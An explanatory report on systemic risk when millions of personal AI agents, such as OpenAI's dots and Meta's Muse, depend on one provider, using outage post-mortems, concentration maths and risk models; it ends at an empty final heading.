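# Systemic risk when millions of personal AI agents run on one model provider

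## Personal agents and the layers they depend on

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, called its principal, across that person's accounts, often without a new prompt each time. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can send emails, fill in forms and place orders. The company that runs the agent's model is its provider. Providers usually run other parts of the system too, often including the computer the agent works on, its memory, and its connections to email, calendars and shops.

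OpenAI and Meta both released personal agents to consumers in autumn 2026. A faulty change to the software behind several million agents can cause millions of mistakes in one afternoon, whereas a human assistant's mistake harms one employer. An attack, a breakdown or a deliberate decision by the provider can affect just as many agents. How much harm this could do depends on which parts the agents share, and those parts are easiest to see by following one job from start to finish.

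### One refund, layer by layer

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises the company's agents, called dots, with a household example. Someone bought a television a few weeks ago, and the store has since cut the price by $300. The dot finds the lower price, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the person approves. Even this one task passes through at least eight layers.

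The principal sees only the app, which for a dot is ChatGPT on a phone, a laptop or the web, or a work chat program such as Slack. Requests for approval appear there, so if the app is down, the dot may have the refund form ready but be unable to get the principal's approval.

The agent software behind the app is an ordinary program that runs the model, gives it tools, and contains the rules for which actions the model's output may trigger. To get the refund, the software needs the receipt in the principal's email, which it reaches through a connection that the provider maintains. A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps this way, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Memory supplies details missing from the receipt, such as the fact that the principal never wants store credit. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with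 context from the memory that ChatGPT already keeps.

The next layer is the model, which at launch was GPT-6 Astra. The software passes it the receipt, the relevant memories and the store's policy, and the model produces the next step, such as opening a page, comparing two dates or drafting a request. All dots use the same model (or the same few), so one person's dot differs from a neighbour's only in its memory, its permissions and the rules around it.

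The dot needs a browser to read the store's website, and the browser runs on a cloud computer that OpenAI assigns to that dot alone. The principal can open it at any time and watch. Such a computer is normally a virtual machine, an isolated share of a larger machine in a data centre, so software separates one person's dot from another's.

Up to this point the principal is dealing with one company. The next layer consists of outside cloud and network firms that carry traffic between the app, the model and the store. The principal rarely sees these firms, but OpenAI's help pages explain what to do when one of them, Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, blocks a visitor. If the store requires a login, the dot may also need 1Password, an outside firm that stores passwords.

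The payment system comes next. In a refund, the money returns by the same route as the original purchase. A dot pays with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The principal confirms every payment, and neither the dot nor the store sees the card number, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026).

The last layer is the merchant, which may refuse an agent's request or never receive it. *Agentic BFCM* (2026) is a running count of agent orders over Black Friday and Cyber Monday by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. It describes two ways agents buy. Some go through a commerce protocol, a channel that the store opens for them. Others click through the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would, so they look a lot like the bots that stores try to keep out. Forter warns merchants that blanket blocks will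 turn real customers away.

All eight layers have to work for the refund to go through. If each layer works 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%, of the time. The chain would then be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single layer.

For a population, the harm from a fault depends largely on how many people share the layer where it occurs. A wrong entry in one dot's memory spoils one refund, while a broken returns page affects all of that store's customers. A fault in the model or the agent software can reach every principal the provider has. A fault at a network company can reach the customers of several rival providers, including people who keep a second agent from another provider as a backup.

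### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to two of its more expensive plans, ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company limited the release because dots use a lot of computing power and because a limited release would show how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide after what it described as efficiency improvements. It has not decided whether free accounts will get them.

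Without being prompted, a dot searches its principal's email and calendar for changes the principal may have missed, such as a jump in the internet bill, and suggests a response. Riley explains that the dot's connections to other apps are read-only during this work, so it can't send a message or alter anything.

Any action a dot takes that could involve the principal's accounts or share information must first pass auto-review, an automated check. Logins and payments need the principal's own approval. Principals can also write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, but they must always do sensitive tasks such as changing a password themselves, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

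These precautions are sensible for one dot, but dots also share auto-review and the monitoring system. If auto-review misses some kind of bad request for one dot, it presumably misses it for all of them. The remaining approvals depend on people reading what they approve.

A dot's working data sits in OpenAI's cloud, and users have fairly coarse control over it. They can tell a dot not to use particular information, but as of early December they cannot delete individual memories. 송 writes that users have to delete the dot to clear what it has built up, and that doing so leaves their ordinary chats, files and separately saved ChatGPT memories in place.

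Meta's equivalent is Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 for adults only. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December. People message Muse in its own app or through WhatsApp. Given a goal, it helps draw up a plan and then works through it by itself. It can browse websites, complete forms or negotiate for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The ABC News story mentions no approval step like the one OpenAI requires, but it is a short launch report, so the omission is weak evidence that Muse lacks one.

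Muse and its user's data are kept on the same virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which Meta calls the Secure VM. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta also plans a "Confidential VM" that would prevent even Meta from viewing the data stored there. This suggests that the current version does not. For purchases, Muse relies on Plaid, an outside firm that links payment apps to bank accounts. Muse is free for most people because Meta intends to take a cut of the purchases Muse makes.

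### How many people have handed over a task

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers across personal and business plans, according to 송's account of OpenAI's figures. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. However, SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Google hasn't explained what it counts as an active user, and that it builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search, so a fair number of those people never chose it. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in June 2026, as Hale reported in *The end of the AI honeymoon* (2026).

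None of those figures counts agents, but some figures for Muse do. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that in the first weeks after launch, over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. By late October Meta claimed more than 10 million users, and Сизов reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily. Taken at face value, these claims imply about 2.5 million daily users. The ratio of Muse's 4 million weekly users to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is 1 to 300.

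The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers, a little over 100 million, is an upper limit on the number of dots. The real figure is surely far lower, because most Plus subscribers only began to get access in December and many people subscribe for the chatbot rather than an agent.

Shopping shows the gap between asking AI for help and delegating to it most clearly, because an order either came from an agent or it didn't. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. The gap in actual behaviour is even wider. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

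송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at under 1%, which turns out to be a very roomy ceiling. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, relays figures from The New York Times: the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, against $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same stretch a year earlier. That is 0.05%, or one dollar in 2,000. Agent orders also tend to be large, averaging $218 on Forter's network against $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's customers look similar, agents placed about one order in 4,400, which is at least in the same region as Manic's count. (The two may rest on some of the same data, so the agreement isn't worth too much.)

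Agents' tiny share of orders doesn't mean that an equally tiny share of people use them, because buying is only part of what agents do. Zuckerberg named email and calendar work among the popular uses of Muse. Agent orders are also growing quickly, though from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many over this year's Black Friday period as in the 2025 season.

No single provider yet hosts most personal agents. Meta comes closest on one measure, the share of agent orders on Forter's network. Meta's Muse placed 53% of those orders in the week of 23 to 29 November, compared with 20% for OpenAI's two shopping products combined and 19% for xAI's Grok. Over the 90 days to 29 November, Muse's share was 47%. Forter's data cover only its own merchants, and the mix shifts quickly enough that a ranking from one month may not hold the next. The share of agent orders handled by stores' ordinary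 pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% in late November, when Muse was in use.

A provider's mistakes can affect many people even if it doesn't have a majority of users. Ten million users is roughly the population of Sweden, and Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

### Systemic risk, monoculture and common-cause failure

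Systemic risk is the risk that a whole population or market is harmed at once, as distinct from the risk to any one member. Unlike a burst pipe in one home, a contaminated reservoir is a systemic problem, because households can't protect themselves from it by maintaining their own plumbing.

A monoculture is a population whose members all rely on the same component and so share its weaknesses. The term comes from farming, but it also applies to a housing estate where the builder fitted the same model of lock to all 200 front doors. A burglar who learns to open one can open them all, and the estate is a monoculture even if it goes years without a burglary. Uniformity also helps with repairs, because a builder who discovers the flaw first can replace every lock in one visit. People who use Muse have different jobs, tastes and bank balances, but they all rely on the same agent software and so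 share its weaknesses.

A common-cause failure happens when one event makes many units fail together. A power cut stops the fridge, the lights and the internet router at once, though none of them is broken, because these very different machines share a power supply. For the same reason, having a choice of providers offers less protection than it seems to. If two rival agents run on different models but depend on the same network company, an outage at that company will still stop both.

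Five mechanisms can turn this kind of dependence into harm for many principals at once:

1. An outage at the provider, or at a company the provider relies on, stops every agent together.
2. An update to the model changes how every agent behaves, whether or not any principal wanted the change.
3. A security flaw that lets an attacker take over one agent will probably let the attacker take over the others.
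4. Agents that run on the same model and read the same information tend to make the same choice at the same time, and a choice that is sensible for one person can empty a shelf or move a price when millions make it.
5. The provider itself can cut people off, or tilt what their agents choose, and a tilt too small for any one principal to notice adds up across millions of decisions.

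## Why shared failures do not average out

An insurer that covers one house may pay nothing for decades and then face a ruinous bill. An insurer that covers a million houses in different towns pays nearly the same total every year, because the fires are independent and a good year in one town offsets a bad year in another. This stops working if all the houses stand below the same dam, because a single failure could flood them all at once.

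A fault at a model provider can affect all its customers at once, so adding customers does not reduce the harm to the average customer on the provider's worst day.

### Ten million agents

Suppose ten million people each have a personal agent, about as many as Meta claims use Muse, and each agent is down on 1% of days. The 1% is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported 98.89% uptime for its claude.ai service over the 90 days to 31 March 2026.

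If the agents fail independently, from separate causes such as an expired password or a full mailbox, about 100,000 of them are down on any given day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily count typically is from the average, is √(10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 315. A day with 102,000 agents down would almost never occur.

If all ten million agents instead run on one provider, and faults at the provider cause all of the failures, then no agents are down on 99% of days and all of them are down on the other 1%. The average is still 100,000 agents down per day. Each person still loses their agent on three or four days a year, so nobody could tell from their own experience whether failures are independent or shared.

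With five equal, independent providers, all five work on 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of days. At least one is down on the other 4.9%, nearly five times as often as a single provider would be, but an outage usually affects only two million people. The average number of people affected per day is still 100,000.

The three arrangements differ in how bad their worst days are. Risk managers measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss over a set fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. On those days, the average share of agents down is about 1% if agents fail independently, 100% if they all use one provider, and about 22% if they are split among five. With five providers, two or more fail together on roughly 0.1% of all days, leaving 40% of agents down, or occasionally more. On the rest of the worst 1% of days, one provider is down and 20% of agents are out.

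That 22% assumes the five providers fail independently. Suppose they all rely on one network company, whose outages stop all five on a further 0.1% of days, or about one day in three years. The average share of agents down rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the expected shortfall rises from 22% to about 30%.

There is some evidence that rival providers fail together. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because small disruptions are common. Anthropic (2026) listed incidents on 10 of the 15 days from 12 to 26 August, most of them affecting only some models or features. If each of the four companies independently had some sort of trouble every other day, all four would have trouble on the same day about once every 16 days, compared with one day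 in 100 million if each were down on only 1% of days. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), which summarises a report by the internet-measurement firm Ookla, is more useful because it deals with causes. It attributes a significant portion of AI downtime to failures at cloud companies, which many AI services share.

Even a weak correlation between agents' failures matters in a population this large. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. If any two agents' failures had a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation would rise from 315 agents to about 31,500. A researcher who compared a few hundred agents would probably miss a correlation that small.

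### The common-shock model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result as their Theorem 2.4. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They split the loss of each agent, numbered k, into a shared part and a private part:

Lₖ = aₖ · M · B + ξₖ

- Lₖ is the loss from agent k over some period, such as a day.
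- B is 1 if the shared shock happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that it happens is p.
- M is the loss that the shock causes for an agent with average exposure.
- aₖ is agent k's own exposure. Someone who delegates everything might have an exposure of 2 and someone who rarely uses their agent 0.1. The average across all agents is 1.
- ξₖ is the private loss, which is independent from agent to agent and of the shock. Its mean is μ.

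Expected shortfall at level τ is the average over the worst 1−τ fraction of days, so at τ = 0.99 it is the average over the worst 1%.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

M · p / (1−τ) + μ

as long as the shock is no more common than the bad days under consideration (p ≤ 1−τ). The ordinary average loss is only M · p + μ. If there is no shared shock, the expected shortfall falls all the way to μ, so the worst days become no worse than the average day.

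The proof starts by averaging the losses over all the agents. By the law of large numbers, the average of the private losses settles down to μ. The average exposure settles down to 1, so the shared part stays at M when the shock happens and zero when it doesn't. With enough agents, then, the average loss has only two possible values, μ on ordinary days and M + μ on shock days. Since shock days are rare enough to fit inside the worst 1−τ of days, they make up a fraction p/(1−τ) of those days. Averaging over the worst days therefore gives M · p/(1−τ) + μ. The number of agents has dropped out, so recruiting more of them can't lower the result. (The remaining step is to check that expected shortfall moves smoothly as the average loss approaches its limit, which it does.)

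The single-provider example is the special case with M = 1, p = 0.01, τ = 0.99 and no private losses, where a day without an agent counts as a loss of 1. The formula then gives 0.01/0.01 = 1, meaning that everyone is without an agent. If p were larger than 1−τ, the worst days would all be shock days and the expected shortfall would be M + μ.

Nagaraj and Lee also work through a case where private losses matter, with M = 1, μ = 0.15, p = 3% and τ = 0.95. The average loss is then 0.18, while the expected shortfall is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75. Their simulations with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, so even a population far smaller than Muse's is close to the limit.

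The idea comes from bank lending, where Vasicek (2002) and Gordy (2003) studied large portfolios of loans. A bank with 100,000 small borrowers can nearly ignore the chance that any one of them loses a job, but it can't ignore a recession, because lending to more people in the same economy exposes it to more of the same risk.

Nagaraj and Lee's result rules out the tempting mistake of treating ten million users as a safety margin, even though the mathematics behind it is simple. A sceptic could fairly object that they assume a shock that hits everyone and then prove that it hits everyone, and I think that is about right as a description of the mathematics.

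The floor's size in practice depends on M and p, which nobody has measured. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their parameters are illustrative and that calibration is largely unsolved, since an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". They recommend assuming a range of bad cases and checking how much the answer changes.

The choice of τ can also hide rare, severe failures. Compare an outage that causes each person a loss of 1 unit on 1% of days with a faulty update that causes each person a loss of 100 units on one day in 10,000. Both have an average loss of 0.01 units a day and an expected shortfall of 1 over the worst 1% of days. Over the worst 0.1% of days, the expected shortfall is still 1 for the outage but 10 for the update. One day in 10,000 is one day in 27 years, so a provider could easily run for a decade without learning that it had this problem.

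The theorem also covers only a shock that reaches agents directly. It leaves out compromises that spread from agent to agent, agents that react to one another, and irreversible harm, all of which the monograph models separately.

### When the worst days matter more

The average loss was the same in all three arrangements. If the harm from lost agents is proportional to the number of people affected, concentration does not change the average harm. Ten million people losing their agents on one day would then be as bad as 100,000 people losing them on each of 100 days.

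If harm grows faster than the number of people affected, relying on one provider does more harm on average than splitting agents equally across five. Suppose each provider is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. A simple model sets a day's harm equal to the square of the share of agents down, so a day with twice as many people affected is four times as bad. With one provider, the average daily harm is 0.01 × 1², or 0.01. With five, it is about 0.00208, nearly all of it from days when just one of them is down. Average harm is therefore about 4.8 times as high with one provider as with five.

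| Arrangement | Average share down | Share down in the worst 1% of days | Cost if harm grows with the square (one provider = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | 1% | about 1% | 1 |
| Five independent providers | 1% | 22% | 21 |
| Five providers with a shared layer | 1.1% | 30% | 31 |
| One provider | 1% | 100% | 100 |

Many real harms from lost agents surely don't grow like this. If an agent can't request a $300 refund today, its user loses a day, and that loss doesn't grow if a stranger's refund is late too. Most household errands seem to be like this.

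Harm grows faster when the affected people all need the same substitute. When their agents stop, people phone the airline, the bank or the pharmacy, which have limited staff. Suppose the phone lines can handle 300,000 extra callers a day and everyone whose agent is down calls once. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is obviously too high. If agents fail independently, the lines can handle all 100,000 callers every day. With five providers, an average of about 85,000 callers a day get no answer, compared with 97,000 with one provider. Splitting the population among five providers barely helps, because most callers get no answer whether two million or ten million people call on the same day.

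If the lines can handle three million callers, they can answer everyone when any one of the five providers fails. The average number of unanswered callers then falls to about 1,000 a day, compared with 70,000 with one provider. The benefit of having five providers therefore depends heavily on whether the fallback can handle a fifth of the population at once. The square rule does not include such a threshold, so its factor of 4.8 is only a rough guide.

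People can also help one another when an agent fails. For example, someone whose agent is down can borrow a relative's to rebook a cancelled flight, but not if both agents run on the same provider and that provider is down.

Some harms, though, grow more slowly than the number of people affected, so it is better for everyone to fail together than separately. If only one tenant's agent fails to pay the rent, the tenant gets a late fee and has to argue with the landlord. If ten million agents miss the same payment date, it is on the news, and landlords and banks will probably waive the fees. Engineers also immediately start work on a fault that affects everyone, whereas a fault that affects one person may sit in a support queue for weeks.

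*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals among its criteria for systemic risk, along with scale, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread. One of its examples is a widely used language model that produces biased results in hiring and lending. Someone turned away by one biased lender can try a competitor, but if the competitors all use the same model, that person has no alternative, so each refusal does more harm than it would alone.

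For personal agents in late 2026, the harm from a short outage is probably close to proportional. Agents placed so few of this year's Black Friday orders that most shops would hardly have noticed if all the agents had stopped. That will change if many people come to rely on agents for medicines, wages or travel and get out of the habit of handling these things themselves.

### The safest choice for each person

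People might create a dangerous concentration even while trying to protect themselves. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can happen with banks. A bank can lower its own chance of failure by spreading its money across different assets. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they end up with similar holdings, and the chance that many fail at once can increase.

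Suppose there are two banks and two independent kinds of asset. In any year, each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate crash and a 2% chance of a severe one. A moderate crash ruins a bank that holds only that asset, but a bank that splits its money equally between the two survives unless the other asset crashes too. A severe crash ruins any bank that holds the asset.

If two banks each specialise in a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If both banks instead split their money between the two assets, each one's chance of failing drops to 4.6%. But they now hold the same assets and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

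In this example, diversified banks are better for society unless two failures at once cost more than five times as much as one, in which case specialised banks are better. Beale and colleagues argue that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail together. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another.

Choosing a provider creates a similar conflict. Suppose one provider is down on 0.5% of days and five others on 1% each. If everyone sensibly picks the most reliable one, each person has half the downtime they would have with any of the others. Under the square rule, however, the harm to the population is 2.4 times what it would be if people were spread evenly over the other five. Nobody can fix this alone, because anyone who switches doubles their own downtime and reduces the concentration by only one person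 in ten million.

The comparison with banks has limits. A failing bank can bring down the institutions that lent to it, whereas most people whose agents stop working just wait. People also choose agents based on price, features and the phone they already own, so reliability may be a small part of why they choose the same provider.

In the models that Beale and colleagues studied, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks are exposed to and how diverse their exposures are. The square rule for agents works the same way. If providers fail independently, each at rate r, the average cost is r² + r(1−r)H, where H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the providers' shares of users. Competition authorities use this index to measure concentration. It equals 1 for a single provider and 0.2 for five with equal shares. Nagaraj and Lee suggest tracking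 a version of it calculated over the models, prompts and tools that agents share.

Forter's late-November figures for each agent's share of orders, with Muse at just over half, give an H of about 0.36. A market with fewer than three equal providers would be as concentrated. Each agent's share of users could be quite different from its share of orders.

### One excellent provider or five mediocre ones

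A defender of concentration could accept all of this and still argue that a big provider may fail so rarely that the shared failures don't matter, because it can afford more engineers, spare capacity and testing than five smaller ones.

This is a good reply, and we can calculate how reliable the single provider would have to be. Suppose each of the five providers is down on 1% of days, independently. If harm is proportional to the number of people affected, the single provider does less harm as soon as it is down on less than 1% of days. Under the square rule, it has to be down on less than about 0.21% of days. To match the five on expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days, the limit is about 0.22%. If harm grows with the cube of the share affected, so that doubling the number of people makes a day eight times as bad, the limit is about 0.045%, which means the single provider would have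 to be around 22 times as reliable as each of the five.

Shared infrastructure can change these limits. If the single provider and the five rivals all rely on the same network company, its outages affect both arrangements equally and the limits stay the same. If only the five rivals rely on it, and its outages stop them all on a further 0.1% of days, the single provider's limit under the square rule rises from about 0.21% to 0.31%.

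Providers do differ in reliability by this much. On its status page, OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026, so it was down 0.09% of the time. Anthropic's figure for claude.ai over roughly the same months implies 1.11% downtime. These are shares of time rather than of days, but the same arithmetic applies. Under the square rule, one provider as reliable as ChatGPT would do better than five independent providers like claude.ai, which together would do about as well as a single provider down 0.23% of the time. It would also do better, though by less, than five providers with the 99.36% uptime that Anthropic reported in late August. Under the cube rule, it would do worse than either group of five. OpenAI's APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, had 99.99% uptime, and a single provider that reliable would do better than either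 group even under the cube rule.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact comparison, because each company measures its own uptime. OpenAI also averages across subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a given customer may have had more downtime than the headline figure implies. More importantly, uptime only counts outages. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions or pays the wrong bill counts as "up", so a provider could have a perfect uptime record and still expose all its users to a bad update or a security flaw. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper covers agents inside a single organisation, but the weakness comes from the similarity of the models, so ten million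 strangers using one provider share it too.

It would also take a long time to establish that a provider was good enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.21% of its days are bad, an observer would need to watch it for about 1,440 days, or nearly four years, without seeing a bad day. In early December 2026, dots and Muse had each been available for less than three months. Providers also replace their models far more often than every four years, so much of a record that long would describe systems people no longer used.

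## Outages that stop every agent at once

Outages are the best documented of the five mechanisms. When a large cloud service fails, its owner usually publishes a post-mortem explaining what broke and why, and many of these describe a similar sequence. A small error occurs in a system that controls thousands of machines, and automation spreads it to all of them. Programs that get no response keep retrying, which adds to the load. Engineers often fix the original fault fairly quickly, but the service can stay down for hours more while they deal with its after-effects.

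### How a small fault becomes a general outage

A large computer service uses ordinary machines to do customers' work, such as storing photos or running a model. A control system controls where those machines send traffic, whom they let in and when they start up. If one machine breaks, the others take over its work, but they can't do that when the control system sends all of them the same bad instruction.

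On the night of 19 October 2025, the address of a database called DynamoDB disappeared from DNS, the system where programs look up its name to get its numerical address. This happened in us-east-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the entry went blank. A program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, and another program, the Enactor, installs them. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor so that the job still gets done if one breaks.

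That night one Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then badly delayed before installing it. Meanwhile a second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor then installed its old list over the new one, and the second deleted that list as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand because the Enactors couldn't. The spare Enactors protected DynamoDB from one kind of failure, but this collision could not have happened with only one Enactor.

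The outage spread because many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual machines. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack among the disrupted services.

Other faults spread faster, because the control system copies a change to every machine it manages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and someone had to repair many of them in person. In June 2025 Google Cloud issued a rule about customers' usage limits with some blank fields. According to Tauschek, automation copied the rule worldwide within seconds, and software that couldn't handle the blanks made many Google services return errors for about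 three hours.

The network company Cloudflare had a similar failure in November 2025. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The company sent the file throughout its network, where it was too big for the software that handles traffic. Cloudflare has machines all over the world to contain local faults, but that did little good once every machine had the same file. Copying such files quickly is reasonable, since they are much less useful a day late.

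A fault at one company can also disrupt another. Some Cloudflare services went down for two hours and 28 minutes during the Google outage because Cloudflare's storage relied on an outside supplier that failed when Google Cloud did.

### Retries and the slow return

Most software retries when a request fails. This is sensible after a dropped connection, but it makes an overload worse. If everyone's software retries, it causes a retry storm, where repeated requests keep the service down after the original fault has gone.

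In a hypothetical example, a service can do 100 units of work a second. Answering a request takes 1 unit, and rejecting one takes 0.2. Users make 90 requests a second, and their software tries each one up to four times. On a normal day, every request succeeds on the first attempt.

Then a fault halves the service's capacity for a few minutes. Most requests fail, the software retries them, and the service soon receives up to 360 attempts a second. When full capacity returns, the service uses so much of it rejecting attempts that they only fall to about 230 a second, and a quarter of requests still fail after four tries. Although the fault is gone and demand hasn't changed, the service will stay overloaded until someone reduces the attempts to below about 150 a second.

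Retries also multiply when several programs stand between the user and the model. If an agent's software, a company's gateway and an internal service each try four times, one request can become 64 (4³). People reduce the load when they lose patience and give up, but an agent instructed to finish a job may keep trying for hours.

Google's incident report on its June 2025 outage describes a similar problem. After engineers disabled the faulty check, the programs restarting in one of Google's largest regions all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. The software lacked the usual precaution of spreading these attempts over random intervals.

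AWS took longer to recover. It restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after they vanished. By then the system that manages its physical servers had lost track of many of them and had to renew a short-lived "lease" with each. There were so many that leases timed out before the system could finish setting them up, which put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system to empty the queues. The system had renewed the leases by 5:28.

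The next system then had a backlog of network settings to deliver, so new virtual machines started without them. Automatic health checks wrongly classed these machines as broken and began removing working capacity from service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 in the afternoon, so more than four-fifths of the outage came after the original fault was repaired. Some customers' databases took until the following morning to recover.

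| Outage | First fault | Fault removed after | Service back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | 78 minutes | about 10 days, for 99% of machines |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a usage rule | about 40 minutes | about 3 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | Blank address for a database | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file | just over 3 hours | almost 6 hours |

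Even a service that avoids collapse needs time to clear its queue after an outage. If it normally uses a fraction u of its capacity, and every request made during an outage of D hours waits its turn, the queue takes D × u/(1−u) hours to clear. After a three-hour outage, that is three hours for a service that normally runs at 50% of capacity, 12 hours at 80%, and 27 hours at 90%. AI providers probably run closer to full capacity, given that OpenAI limited the release of dots because of the computing power they use. But many people drop their question when a chatbot fails, so a chatbot's queue should clear sooner than the formula predicts.

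Estimates of what these outages cost come mostly from firms that serve insurers. Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that CrowdStrike's update directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. For the AWS outage, the risk modeller CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million. Parametrix's figure counts losses rather than insurance payouts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither includes household losses, which would matter most for personal agents.

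### How AI providers fail

Outages at AI companies begin in much the same way. OpenAI has published post-mortems for at least six outages between March and July 2026. Three began with a configuration change, two with maintenance, and one when an internal scheduler ran a large batch of delayed jobs at once, and none started in a model.

The outage of 2 June went through nearly every stage on a small scale. A configuration change made one internal service connect repeatedly to a system that other services shared, as OpenAI (2026) explains. This used up capacity, so ChatGPT users had trouble logging in. Requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed because the system that checks whether a customer has sent too many requests was malfunctioning, and Codex treated the lack of a proper answer as a "yes". As a result, customers who had done nothing unusual got a message that they were over their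 limit. The outage lasted about two and a quarter hours.

The 23 July outage began when a supplier's maintenance system took more network equipment out of use than intended, cutting off traffic to one region. According to OpenAI (2026), service had begun to recover after about three and a half hours when the supplier's automatic defences against floods of junk traffic started dropping genuine traffic, causing a second wave of errors. Full recovery took six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI doesn't explain why the defences switched on, but a rush of returning users can look like an attack.

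Two days later OpenAI had another outage, in two bursts, after an incompatible update stopped a service from retrieving essential user data. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that it was the company's fourth disruption in four days and that 10 million people were using OpenAI's agents.

In early September, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. ChatGPT's downtime was four times what it had been in the winter, when OpenAI reported 99.91% uptime, while claude.ai's had roughly halved.

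Ordinary cloud services aim much higher. AWS promises 99.99% monthly uptime for virtual machines across a region and refunds part of the bill when it falls short. That allows about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, a small fraction of what either chatbot had. But a single long outage can greatly reduce actual uptime. If every hour of the October 2025 outage counted as downtime, us-east-1's uptime for that month would be only 98%, though this overstates the downtime because virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy.

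In January 2026, Anthropic reported 24 incidents lasting 88.8 hours in total, and OpenAI reported 14 lasting 44.8 hours, according to IsDown (2026), a service that collects status reports. Those totals are 12% and 6% of the month, far more than either company's downtime, because most incidents affect only some users or models. IsDown warns against using such figures to rank the companies, since the companies differ in size. A company will also look worse if it honestly reports small faults that others leave out.

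### When everyone moves to a rival

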